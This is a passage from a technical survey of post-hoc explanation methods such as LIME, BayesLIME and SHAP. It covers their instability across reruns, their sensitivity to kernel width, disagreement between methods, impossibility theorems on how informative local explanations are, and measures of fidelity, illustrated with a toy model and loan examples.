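The variance formula also estimates how many more queries a chosen precision requires. For images of a handwritten 4, the estimate ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the higher levels of certainty, so a fixed number would be too large for some images and too small for others. Slack and colleagues also reduced the number of queries by choosing samples whose outputs the surrogate was least sure of. On photographs of French bulldogs, the explanation settled after a couple of hundred queries, compared with over 1,000 for random sampling.

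In one study, 31 people tried to identify handwritten digits after the parts that LIME or BayesLIME scored highest had been hidden. They got 30.7% of the images wrong when BayesLIME's choices were hidden and 25.7% wrong when LIME's were. This suggests that BayesLIME found the parts people need to recognise a digit better than LIME did, but those may not be the parts the network uses.

### Rerunning SHAP

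KernelSHAP's explanations also depend on which randomly drawn rows of data supply its replacement values. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times, using a different set of 100 rows each time, a number common in SHAP's tutorials. In one example, a neural network rejected a loan application. The top three reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account and credit history in another.

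That example is more extreme than most. The usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs on the same dataset with the same type of network. But on a larger dataset of borrowers, Give Me Some Credit, two runs gave different top features 42.9% of the time. Choosing the 100 rows more carefully reduced this only to 32.0%. Explanations of high-confidence predictions also varied on this dataset, sometimes more than those of uncertain ones.

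The scores barely changed between runs. Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between the lists of scores from each pair of runs, and it almost never exceeded the threshold they had set for a large difference. The rankings still changed because many features had nearly equal scores. An engineer who monitors only the size of the scores would therefore call these explanations stable, even though a letter giving an applicant the top three reasons could differ each time.

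A larger sample of rows brings the scores closer to those from the full training data, but takes longer to compute. Explaining 9,000 predictions once, with 100 rows each, took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor. They also retrained the models with new random seeds. On the two smaller datasets, this generally changed the explanations more than rerunning KernelSHAP did. Averaging more KernelSHAP runs would not remove those differences, because retraining changes the model.

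### The width of the neighbourhood

LIME's kernel width, $\sigma$, controls how local the explanation is, and its effect on the toy model has an exact formula. If $D^2$ is the number of features removed, $z_2$ and $z_3$ each score

$$\frac{0.4}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}} .$$

| Kernel width | Share of total weight on the input itself | Score of $z_1$ | Score of $z_2$ and $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.30 | 0.39 |
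| 0.9 | 46% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Changing the width from 0.9 to 1 moves $z_1$ from last place to first. These scores come from all eight possible inputs, so the change is not due to chance.

A narrow kernel can push every score to zero when there are many features. Suppose the width is 1 for the forty-word review, and let $D^2$ again count the words removed. A typical sample has lost twenty words, so its weight is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths. The surrogate effectively has only the original review to fit, and a constant can do that. LIME's fit also usually includes a small penalty on large scores, which then pushes them all to zero. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect with a classifier of wines. At LIME's default width for tables, 0.75, one wine got an ordinary explanation. At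 0.1 every score was zero, and at 100 the features ranked in a different order.

If the kernel is too wide, the surrogate describes a region much larger than the input's surroundings. Zhang and colleagues generated data with eight features, using a decision tree that split the data into six regions by the values of three features. Within each region, a different set of three features determined the answer. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on a point in each region. For several of the points, LIME mostly selected the features that divided the regions. When the researchers sampled from a range a tenth as wide for one of these points, LIME selected the three features that mattered within that point's region. Both explanations are correct for their own neighbourhoods, so someone has to decide which neighbourhood the question is about.

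### Where LIME's scores converge

With enough samples, LIME's scores at a given width approach fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived formulas for these values when the model is linear. The values are proportional to the model's gradient, so LIME finds features that matter, but poorly chosen parameters can make it miss important ones.

At some kernel widths, LIME can give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output. Suppose a model with two binary features outputs $0.5 + 0.3a - 0.4ab$, and both features are present in the input. Adding $a$ raises the output by 0.3 when $b$ is absent and lowers it by 0.1 when $b$ is present. With $D^2$ defined as before, LIME's score for $a$ is $0.3 - 0.4/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which is negative for narrow kernels and positive for wide ones. The score is zero at a width of about 0.95, and more samples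 at that width would only bring the estimate closer to zero.

Garreau and von Luxburg extended their analysis to other kinds of model in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). LIME correctly ignores features that a linear model doesn't use. For models such as decision trees, which divide the data into regions and give a constant output in each, they found artefacts that can make the explanation misleading.

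For linear models of text, the values that LIME's scores converge to are also known. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) considers models that multiply each word's TF-IDF value by a coefficient and add up the products. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is common in the document and rare in others. At the default settings, LIME's score for a word converges to about 1.36 times that word's product. This factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change their ranking. The formula matched the results of 100 runs of LIME.

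### Locality and fidelity

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME on the premise that a complicated model behaves more simply near a single input, so a narrower neighbourhood should allow a better fit. Gaudel and colleagues found that narrowing LIME's neighbourhood often worsens the fit. LIME can only remove features completely, so it has no samples very close to the input, and narrowing the kernel reduces the weight of the samples it does have.

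s-LIME, an alternative to LIME, draws new samples to suit the width $\sigma$. For an image, it fades each patch towards black by a random amount between zero and $\sigma$, and weights all samples equally. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the scores approach the gradient of the model's output with respect to the patches, if that gradient exists. Fading also lets s-LIME distinguish the product of $z_2$ and $z_3$ from their minimum, which LIME could not do. Near (1,1,1), s-LIME gives $z_2$ a score of about 0.4 for the product and 0.2 for the minimum.

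For each method, Gaudel and colleagues chose the width that gave the best average fit. On Cifar10, a set of small photographs, the average $R^2$ for the neural network AlexNet was 0.84 with s-LIME and 0.55 with LIME. But each method has its own neighbourhood, and a surrogate can fit a tiny one more easily. Comparing explanations with the features a model is known to use is more convincing. For a logistic regression trained on COMPAS data, which concern criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, s-LIME recovered all the important features and LIME recovered 52%.

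s-LIME doesn't work for text, because there is no way to fade a word by half. It also has little to offer for decision trees and random forests at small widths. Their outputs are flat except for sudden jumps, so a small enough neighbourhood usually contains no change at all and every score is zero. Even for smooth models there is no single best width. For one neural network, the widths that fitted three inputs best were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

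### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Most used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it was pointless to compare the scores directly, since a LIME weight and a Shapley value are different quantities. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One gave the example of two explanations of a refused loan, in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

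Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, illustrated here with the toy model. Occlusion gives the model's three features scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, and their Shapley values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The first four measures below use each method's top two features, with ties going to the lower-numbered feature.

| Measure | What it calculates | Occlusion and Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
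| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings of chosen features (here all three) | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 0.33 |

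By most of these measures the two explanations disagree badly, although both are correct.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and photographs. They took enough samples for the scores to settle, or far more than earlier work recommended, so chance explains little of the disagreement they found. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. The methods also tended to disagree more about neural networks than about logistic regression.

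LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The patches came from hand-drawn outlines of objects, which probably left few features to rank. Two of the gradient methods, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001 on photographs.

### How practitioners chose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half from academia and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose a method that multiplies the gradient by the input in only 7.0% of the disagreements that involved that method. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published. Almost as many were about the explanation matching their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Another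 23% were about LIME or SHAP being well suited to tabular data.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two suggested measuring fidelity, and the measures of fidelity also disagree. The samples are small. Krishna and colleagues also deliberately chose conflicting explanations, so the second study shows how people settle disagreements but not how often they face them.

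### One model, several neighbourhoods

Krishna and colleagues describe later work by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju that explains much of this disagreement. Han and colleagues showed that the leading methods all approximate the model with a linear function near the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the approximation's error.

The toy model fits this account because the score of $z_2$ depends on how often $z_3$ is present in the neighbourhood. With occlusion, $z_3$ is always present and $z_2$ scores 0.4. With Shapley values, $z_3$ is present half the time and $z_2$ scores 0.2. LIME with a width of 1 falls in between, at 0.29. More queries would not make these methods agree, because each score is already correct for its own neighbourhood.

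Han and colleagues recommend choosing the method that approximates the model most faithfully over the inputs of interest. The user still has to decide which inputs those are. Someone who wants to know what would happen if one fact on a loan application changed needs inputs that differ from the application only in that fact. A regulator reviewing all of the lender's decisions would need a much wider range of inputs.

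### When every run agrees

Zhang and colleagues also ran LIME 50 times on a random forest that imitates the COMPAS risk score. LIME kept selecting the same features, including race and age, across runs and for two different defendants, so the researchers considered these explanations trustworthy. This consistency rules out chance as the reason LIME selected race, but every run used the same settings and the same kind of surrogate, so any error these cause would recur each time.

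BayesLIME's intervals have the same limitation. In the fraud check described earlier, which flags an order when exactly one of two addresses is abroad, a surrogate with equal weights gives both addresses a score of zero. After 10,000 queries, a 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.02, even though the two addresses alone determine the output. BayesLIME separately reports how badly the surrogate fits, which would reveal the problem here. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when the model is highly nonlinear near the input.

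A good fit doesn't guarantee a useful score either. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) applied LIME to a linear model that put large weights on the pixels of one patch. The patch was already black, so blackening it changed nothing. The theory predicted a score of zero, and LIME returned zero in all five runs.

Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem with a popular way to make SHAP more consistent, which replaces the random rows of data with the averages of a few clusters. This made explanations much more similar between reruns. But for a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three features differed substantially from those calculated with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with only 6% when the rows were chosen randomly. Cluster averages describe a different population from the real borrowers, so Hwang and colleagues treat the resulting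 explanations as answers to a different question rather than as simple errors. A lender using this method would give an applicant nearly the same reasons every time, but often not the reasons it would find by comparing the applicant with its actual borrowers.

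## How much can a local explanation tell us about a complex model?

Even with a suitable baseline and plenty of queries, a local explanation describes only one prediction. Most readers want to know about other inputs too. For example, an applicant whose low income counted against her wants to know how the model would treat her if she earned more. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue that for a complex model, the explanation may give her no information about this. They conjecture that only simple models have useful local explanations for every input, and they prove a version of this conjecture.

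### What makes an explanation informative

What a reader learns from an explanation depends on what she already knew about the model. Günther and colleagues represent that knowledge as a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees that ask at most three questions before giving an output. The prediction $f(x_0)$ rules out every function with a different output at $x_0$, which leaves

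$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\} .$$

The explanation $E(f, x_0)$ narrows this to the functions that would also have had the same explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\} .$$

Suppose a reader learns that the toy model's output at (1,1,1) is 0.8 and that its Shapley values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. If she knows that the model is a weighted sum, only one function fits, $0.1 + 0.3z_1 + 0.2z_2 + 0.2z_3$. If the model could be any function of three binary features, infinitely many fit, including this sum and the toy model itself. She then can't predict the effect of removing $z_2$, which lowers the output by 0.2 in the sum and by 0.4 in the toy model.

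Ruling out a few functions is not enough to make an explanation useful. A decision tree's gradient is zero everywhere except at its jumps, so a reader who learns that the gradient at $x_0$ is zero can rule out only the trees that jump exactly there. Günther and colleagues therefore require the explanation to leave a less complex set of functions, and they measure complexity by how well a set can match random labels. Draw $n$ random inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the set that matches the labels best. The average quality of that match is the set's Rademacher complexity:

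$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\Bigr] .$$

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, while a set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because labels chosen by coin toss match that function's outputs as often as they don't. An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})$ is strictly smaller than $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$.

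Many measures of fidelity give a high score to an "explanation" that only repeats the model's prediction, because it is perfectly accurate. The definition avoids this problem by counting only what an explanation rules out beyond what the prediction already does.

### Changing a function around one input

A reader who knows that a model is linear can work out the whole model from its prediction and gradient at one input. This no longer works if the function might oscillate slightly around a straight line. The function $x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$ stays within 0.001 of $x$, but its slope at zero is 6 instead of 1. With a minus sign in front of the sine, the slope at zero is −4, even though the function still rises over any distance greater than 0.002.

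Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are not informative about such wiggly functions, however small the wiggles, or about the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof takes any $n$ random inputs with any labels and starts from a function in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ that matches the labels as well as possible. None of the random inputs is exactly $x_0$, so a small region around $x_0$ contains none of them. Bending the function inside this region can make its slope at $x_0$ equal the gradient in the explanation without changing its outputs at the $n$ inputs. The bent function belongs to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ and matches the labels equally well, so the two sets have the same complexity.

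The argument also applies to LIME when LIME replaces removed features with fixed values. It then queries a finite number of inputs, and one can change the function's shape around each of them.

### SHAP and Anchors on decision trees

Although SHAP averages the model's output over inputs far from $x_0$, interventional Shapley values depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. With two features, these inputs form a cross centred on $x_0$. If both features vary continuously, a random input almost never lands on the cross. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny box around each of the $n$ random inputs, clear of the cross, and give that box whatever label the coin toss requires. The rest of the tree can still produce the required Shapley values, so SHAP is not informative about the set of all decision trees.

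A tree of depth at most $K$ divides the inputs into at most $2^K$ boxes. Matching enough random inputs can use up all of these boxes, leaving none to adjust to produce the required average. So SHAP is informative about shallow trees if $n$ is large enough.

The failure can occur even when features don't interact. Günther and colleagues prove the same result for sums of deep trees that each use a single feature. SHAP recovers each feature's exact contribution to such a model, but only at the feature's current value, and a deep tree can give a completely different contribution at a nearby value.

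Binary features behave differently because inputs often share values. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative if a model's output is constant within each cell of a known grid and the data cover the whole grid. The toy model's eight inputs form such a grid. Shapley values reveal the average output, which limits the outputs the cells can have. But if the data lie only on the diagonal of a two-feature grid and the reader already knows the average, SHAP is not informative, because the cells off the diagonal can produce any Shapley values without affecting any real prediction, much as $6x_1 - 5x_2$ did when $x_2$ was a copy of $x_1$.

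An Anchors rule with 100% precision is informative even about trees of unlimited depth, because the model makes the same decision throughout the region the rule covers. If precision is below 100%, a deep tree's exceptions can lie exactly where the random inputs fall, so the rule is informative about shallow trees but not deep ones. Anchors can only estimate precision by sampling, so it usually can't establish that a rule has no exceptions.

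This result also shows how strict the definition of "informative" is. If a rule has 99% precision, 99 in 100 applicants who satisfy it get the same decision, which most people would find useful. The rule still doesn't count as informative because, for any finite group of applicants, some deep tree with the same precision gives all of them the opposite decision.

Günther and colleagues later retitled their paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which shifts the emphasis from when explanations fail to when they succeed. The 2025 version already covered both. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, a follow-up by the same group (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), still describes the central result in the original way, that local attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models.

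### Adding a guarantee

A gradient becomes informative if the reader also knows that the model is smooth. A limit on the slope is not enough, since a function with gentle slopes can still change direction abruptly. Günther and colleagues also limit how fast the slope can change, to at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. For one feature, calculus then guarantees that

$$\bigl|f(x) - f(x_0) - f'(x_0)(x - x_0)\bigr| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}(x - x_0)^2 .$$

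Suppose an applicant scores 0.54, needs 0.6, and learns that at her current income, her score rises by 0.01 for every extra 1,000. If $\beta$ is 0.0004, with income in thousands, earning 10,000 more would give her between 0.62 and 0.66, enough for approval. If $\beta$ is 0.001, the range is 0.59 to 0.69, and she can't be sure of approval. The gradient is informative in the formal sense for both values of $\beta$. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals, and they leave open how smooth a model must be for practical use.

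The applicant can't work out $\beta$ from her explanation, so the lender would have to disclose it. Alternatively, the lender could guarantee that the explanation holds over a region. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative if it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. Outside that radius, the reader needs to know only that the model's slope is bounded.

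A region can distinguish models with the same scores. Occlusion gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 at (1,1,1) whether the toy model multiplies $z_2$ by $z_3$ or takes the smaller of the two. Let the features take values in between, and use the scores as slopes:

$$0.8 + 0.3(z_1 - 1) + 0.4(z_2 - 1) + 0.4(z_3 - 1) .$$

This formula is accurate to within 0.01 for the product as long as no feature moves more than 0.158 from 1, but for the minimum that distance is only 0.025. Someone who received the distance along with the scores would know how far to trust them.

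*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate the region around an input where a local explanation holds, using only queries to the model. The user sets a minimum fidelity, meaning how closely the explanation must match the model, and the method looks for the largest cube around the input in which the explanation always meets that minimum. It queries the model at points in a trial cube and compares each output with the explanation's prediction. It then tries a larger cube if every point passes, or a smaller one if any point fails. The most sophisticated version concentrates its queries around the points where the explanation fits worst.

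No finite number of queries can check every point in a cube, so the guarantee is probabilistic. If the explanation fails in 1% of the region being tested, 500 random queries have only a 0.7% chance of missing every failure. If it fails in one part in 100,000, the chance of missing every failure is 99.5%. Concentrating the queries helps if the fit worsens gradually towards the failure, but it may not find an isolated spike. The proofs about complex models also rely on small exceptions of this kind, which certification by queries can't rule out unless something else is known about the model.

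A lender that can inspect its own model may be able to give the exact limits of an explanation. Günther and colleagues (2026) propose that lenders state these limits on an "explanation card". Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data and a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar applicant who would get a different decision. The card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. It adds that more savings would also work, that housing makes no difference, and that the advice may no longer hold if the applicant changes jobs or opens a checking account. An applicant given only the advice can't know these limits and might well open a checking account while saving.

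### Predicting the effect of a change

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask a more specific question about using explanations, which is whether someone can tell from a feature's score how the output would change if that feature changed slightly. An applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise the score the model gives her, and a hospital might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

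Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up exactly, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

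Two models that score applicants on income alone show why such methods fail:

| Income | 20,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Peaked model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Scores change linearly between these incomes. The applicant earns 40,000 and the baseline is someone who earns 20,000, so income has a Shapley value of $0.50 - 0.30 = 0.20$ in both models. Earning 5,000 more would raise her score in the steady model and lower it in the peaked one. If both models instead gave a score of 0.50 at 20,000, the Shapley value would be zero, but the models would behave the same as before near 40,000.

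Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model can have any given score together with any given behaviour near the input, under two conditions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also include models that combine that behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

They conclude that users can't in general do better than "random guessing", which has a precise meaning here. Suppose a rule responds to the Shapley value of 0.20 by answering "a higher income helps" with probability $p$. It is right about the steady model with probability $p$ and about the peaked model with probability $1-p$. These add up to 1 for every possible rule, including a coin toss. In the theorem, a rule's success rate is its rate on the worst model of each kind:

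$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Specificity is the lowest success rate among models with one behaviour, such as a falling score, and sensitivity is the lowest among models with the other behaviour. The theorem means that no way of reading the SHAP score is guaranteed to be right more than half the time for every model in the set. It doesn't imply that people who rely on SHAP are wrong half the time about the models they actually use.

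Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance, using simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. For certain baselines, the attribution and the curve's slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs in at least a quarter of cases. With $n = 2$ and a baseline split evenly between −0.9 and 0.9, the attribution is $0.19a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so their signs differ for about 31% of curves. The attribution is negative for almost every curve, so using it to predict the slope's sign is no more accurate than always guessing that the curve is falling.

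### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can query the two income models can tell them apart by submitting the application with an income of 45,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach, in which users define their question precisely and then query the model at the relevant inputs instead of inferring an answer from a general-purpose score.

Their example tests whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can ever change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, or whether the feature has no effect at all. The model must have a known limit $L$ on how steeply its output can change. The test tries $n$ random values of the feature and reports an effect if it finds a change. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

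$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n} .$$

The limit on steepness makes this possible, because an output that changes by $\varepsilon$ at one value must also change somewhat at nearby values. If $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The same limit doesn't help SHAP, because Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also holds for models that satisfy the limit.

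The queries needed grow exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of queries at roughly 20,000 for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark. Direct queries also don't help an applicant who receives a letter with three reasons and has no access to the model.

The gradient also gives a reliable answer for small enough changes. At an income of 40,000, it is 0.01 per thousand in the steady model and −0.02 per thousand in the peaked one. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative about complex models, but this is compatible with the result from Bilodeau and colleagues because the two groups study different questions. Bilodeau and colleagues consider changes as small as necessary, while Günther and colleagues consider what can be learned from the gradient about randomly drawn inputs.

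### How far the theorems reach

The negative results depend on which models the reader considers possible. If a model could be any differentiable function, even a list of a million queries and their outputs would be uninformative by Günther and colleagues' definition, because a differentiable function can pass through all million points and still match any labels at $n$ new ones. Their theorem for differentiable functions therefore reflects the lack of prior knowledge as much as the weakness of gradients.

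Trained models may belong to a much smaller set of functions. Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers that are accurate even though their slopes change slowly. But trained models can be complex too. In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues plot the decisions of a random forest where the decision becomes favourable as working hours increase, then unfavourable again as they increase further. An applicant told to work more hours would have no way of knowing that working too many would reverse the decision.

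Bilodeau and colleagues tested the worst-case objection by training ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the feature had an unusually large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did on the image datasets.

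The poor results on direction may be partly due to how the researchers read the scores. They took a higher attribution as evidence that increasing the feature would raise the output, which they say is consistent with how others use these methods. But as in the earlier example of income and credit scores, a linear model's Shapley values change sign for people below average, so this reading would do no better than chance on symmetric data. The sign change may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no value lies below the minimum. It doesn't affect the question about unusually large effects, because the researchers ignored the sign there.

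A simple model doesn't guarantee a useful attribution either. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem assumes complex functions, and proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores given to whole groups, like the score $z_2$ and $z_3$ shared when they were merged into one patch.

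Both sets of theorems concern a single explanation, and several explanations may reveal more. With the same baseline, income has a Shapley value of 0.20 at 40,000 and 0.25 at 45,000 in the steady model, compared with 0.20 and 0.10 in the peaked model, so explanations for two applicants are enough to distinguish the models. The two explanations reveal what happens at 45,000, but not at 42,000 unless the reader knows that the model is reasonably smooth. Günther and colleagues expect that enough explanations could show whether a model uses a discriminatory feature, though their negative results still hold for any number of explanations if each one is uninformative. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many decisions and explanations outsiders would have to pool to check that a provider's explanations are consistent.

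## How is fidelity measured, and why do the measures disagree?

A theorem about what a method can do in general doesn't establish how accurate a particular explanation is. Formal requirements don't establish this either. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that giving every pixel the same score satisfies several proposed axioms, including implementation invariance. Researchers therefore test fidelity by experiment, but they have devised many measures, and two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

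### What each measure rewards

The most familiar measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that a surrogate $g$ reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-\bar f\bigr)^2} ,$$

where $\pi(z)$ is the weight of sample $z$ and $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. It rewards imitation. Bodria and colleagues describe this kind of fidelity as a comparison on the same samples that trained the surrogate, so a good result need not carry over to other inputs.

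$R^2$ also depends on the surrogate's intercept, which a list of three scores leaves out. The two surrogates fitted to the toy model in the first section both have the weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and differ only in their intercepts. Over all eight inputs, counted equally, this difference makes $R^2$ 0.81 for the equal-weight fit and 0.62 for KernelSHAP's.

Infidelity grades the scores themselves by treating them as predictions. Let $\phi$ be the list of scores and $I$ a change subtracted from the input. The scores predict that the output will fall by $\phi \cdot I$, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction over a chosen distribution of changes:

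$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr] .$$

Faithfulness correlation is more lenient. It removes random sets $S$ of a fixed size and calculates the correlation between the fall in output and the total score of the removed features:

$$\operatorname{Corr}_S\Bigl(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr) ,$$

where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input without the features in $S$. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the correlation unchanged but ruin the infidelity.

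Both measures depend on which features the tester removes together. At (1,1,1), occlusion gives the toy model's features scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, while the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2:

| Measure | Features removed | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | One at a time | 0 | 0.027 |
| Infidelity | Every possible set | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | One at a time | 1 | −1 |
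| Faithfulness correlation | Two at a time | −1 | 1 |

Occlusion is better when the tester removes single features, and Shapley values are better otherwise. Removing $z_2$ and $z_3$ together lowers the output by 0.4, but their occlusion scores add up to 0.8. Because $z_2$ and $z_3$ are interchangeable, each correlation is computed from only two distinct points, which makes it as extreme as possible.

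### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations only name the important features. Two common measures for these are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If $R$ is the set of named features and $x_R$ is the input with only those features kept,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R) .$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when the named features disappear, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when everything else disappears, so lower is better. Both sound like reasonable requirements, but they disagree about the toy model:

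| Features named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| $z_2$ | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| $z_2$ and $z_3$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Naming only $z_2$ scores better on comprehensiveness than naming only $z_1$, because removing $z_2$ eliminates the whole joint effect of 0.4. It scores worse on sufficiency, because $z_2$ contributes nothing without $z_3$. The two measures also disagree about pairs. Once an explanation names $z_2$, adding $z_3$ doesn't improve comprehensiveness, because removing $z_2$ already eliminates the joint effect. But the pair $z_2$ and $z_3$ has the best sufficiency, and it was also the Anchors rule for this input.

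Shanklin and colleagues construct a similar conflict with four features and three lists of scores. One list is best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers their model's output, so the conflict doesn't depend on erratic model behavior.

Deletion and insertion curves extend these two measures to a full ranking. Deletion removes features one after another, starting with the highest score, and a faster fall is better. Insertion starts from the baseline and restores features in the same order, and a faster rise is better. One way to summarise a deletion curve is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

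$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \bigl[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr] ,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals. In the toy model, removing $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ in that order gives outputs of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and an AOPC of 0.425. Starting with $z_2$ and then removing $z_1$ raises it to 0.45. For insertion, however, starting with $z_1$ is better. The outputs then average 0.425, compared with 0.35 for starting with $z_2$.

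The choice of $L$ also affects which order scores higher. After one removal, occlusion's order ($z_2$, $z_3$, $z_1$) has an AOPC of 0.2, compared with 0.15 for the order of the Shapley values ($z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$). After all three removals, occlusion's order has the lower AOPC, at 0.375 compared with 0.425.

### Testing a method with its own perturbations

Occlusion was certain to get a perfect infidelity of 0, because its scores are the changes in output after single removals and the test compared them with those same changes. LIME has a similar advantage on $R^2$, because its weights are fitted to make the squared error on its samples small. A good score in such a test shows that the explanation was calculated correctly, but adds little evidence about how the model treats other inputs.

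The test and the method can also share a mistake. If LIME hides hair with black patches that the classifier mistakes for black hair, and a deletion test uses the same patches, the two will agree because both record the model's response to the patch. Ademi and colleagues' tests of POMELO, described earlier, favoured methods in this way.

Using a different fill-in for the test removes this advantage but makes a low score ambiguous. The explanation may be poor, or it may just describe the model's response to grey patches when the test used random colours.

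### Removing features and retraining

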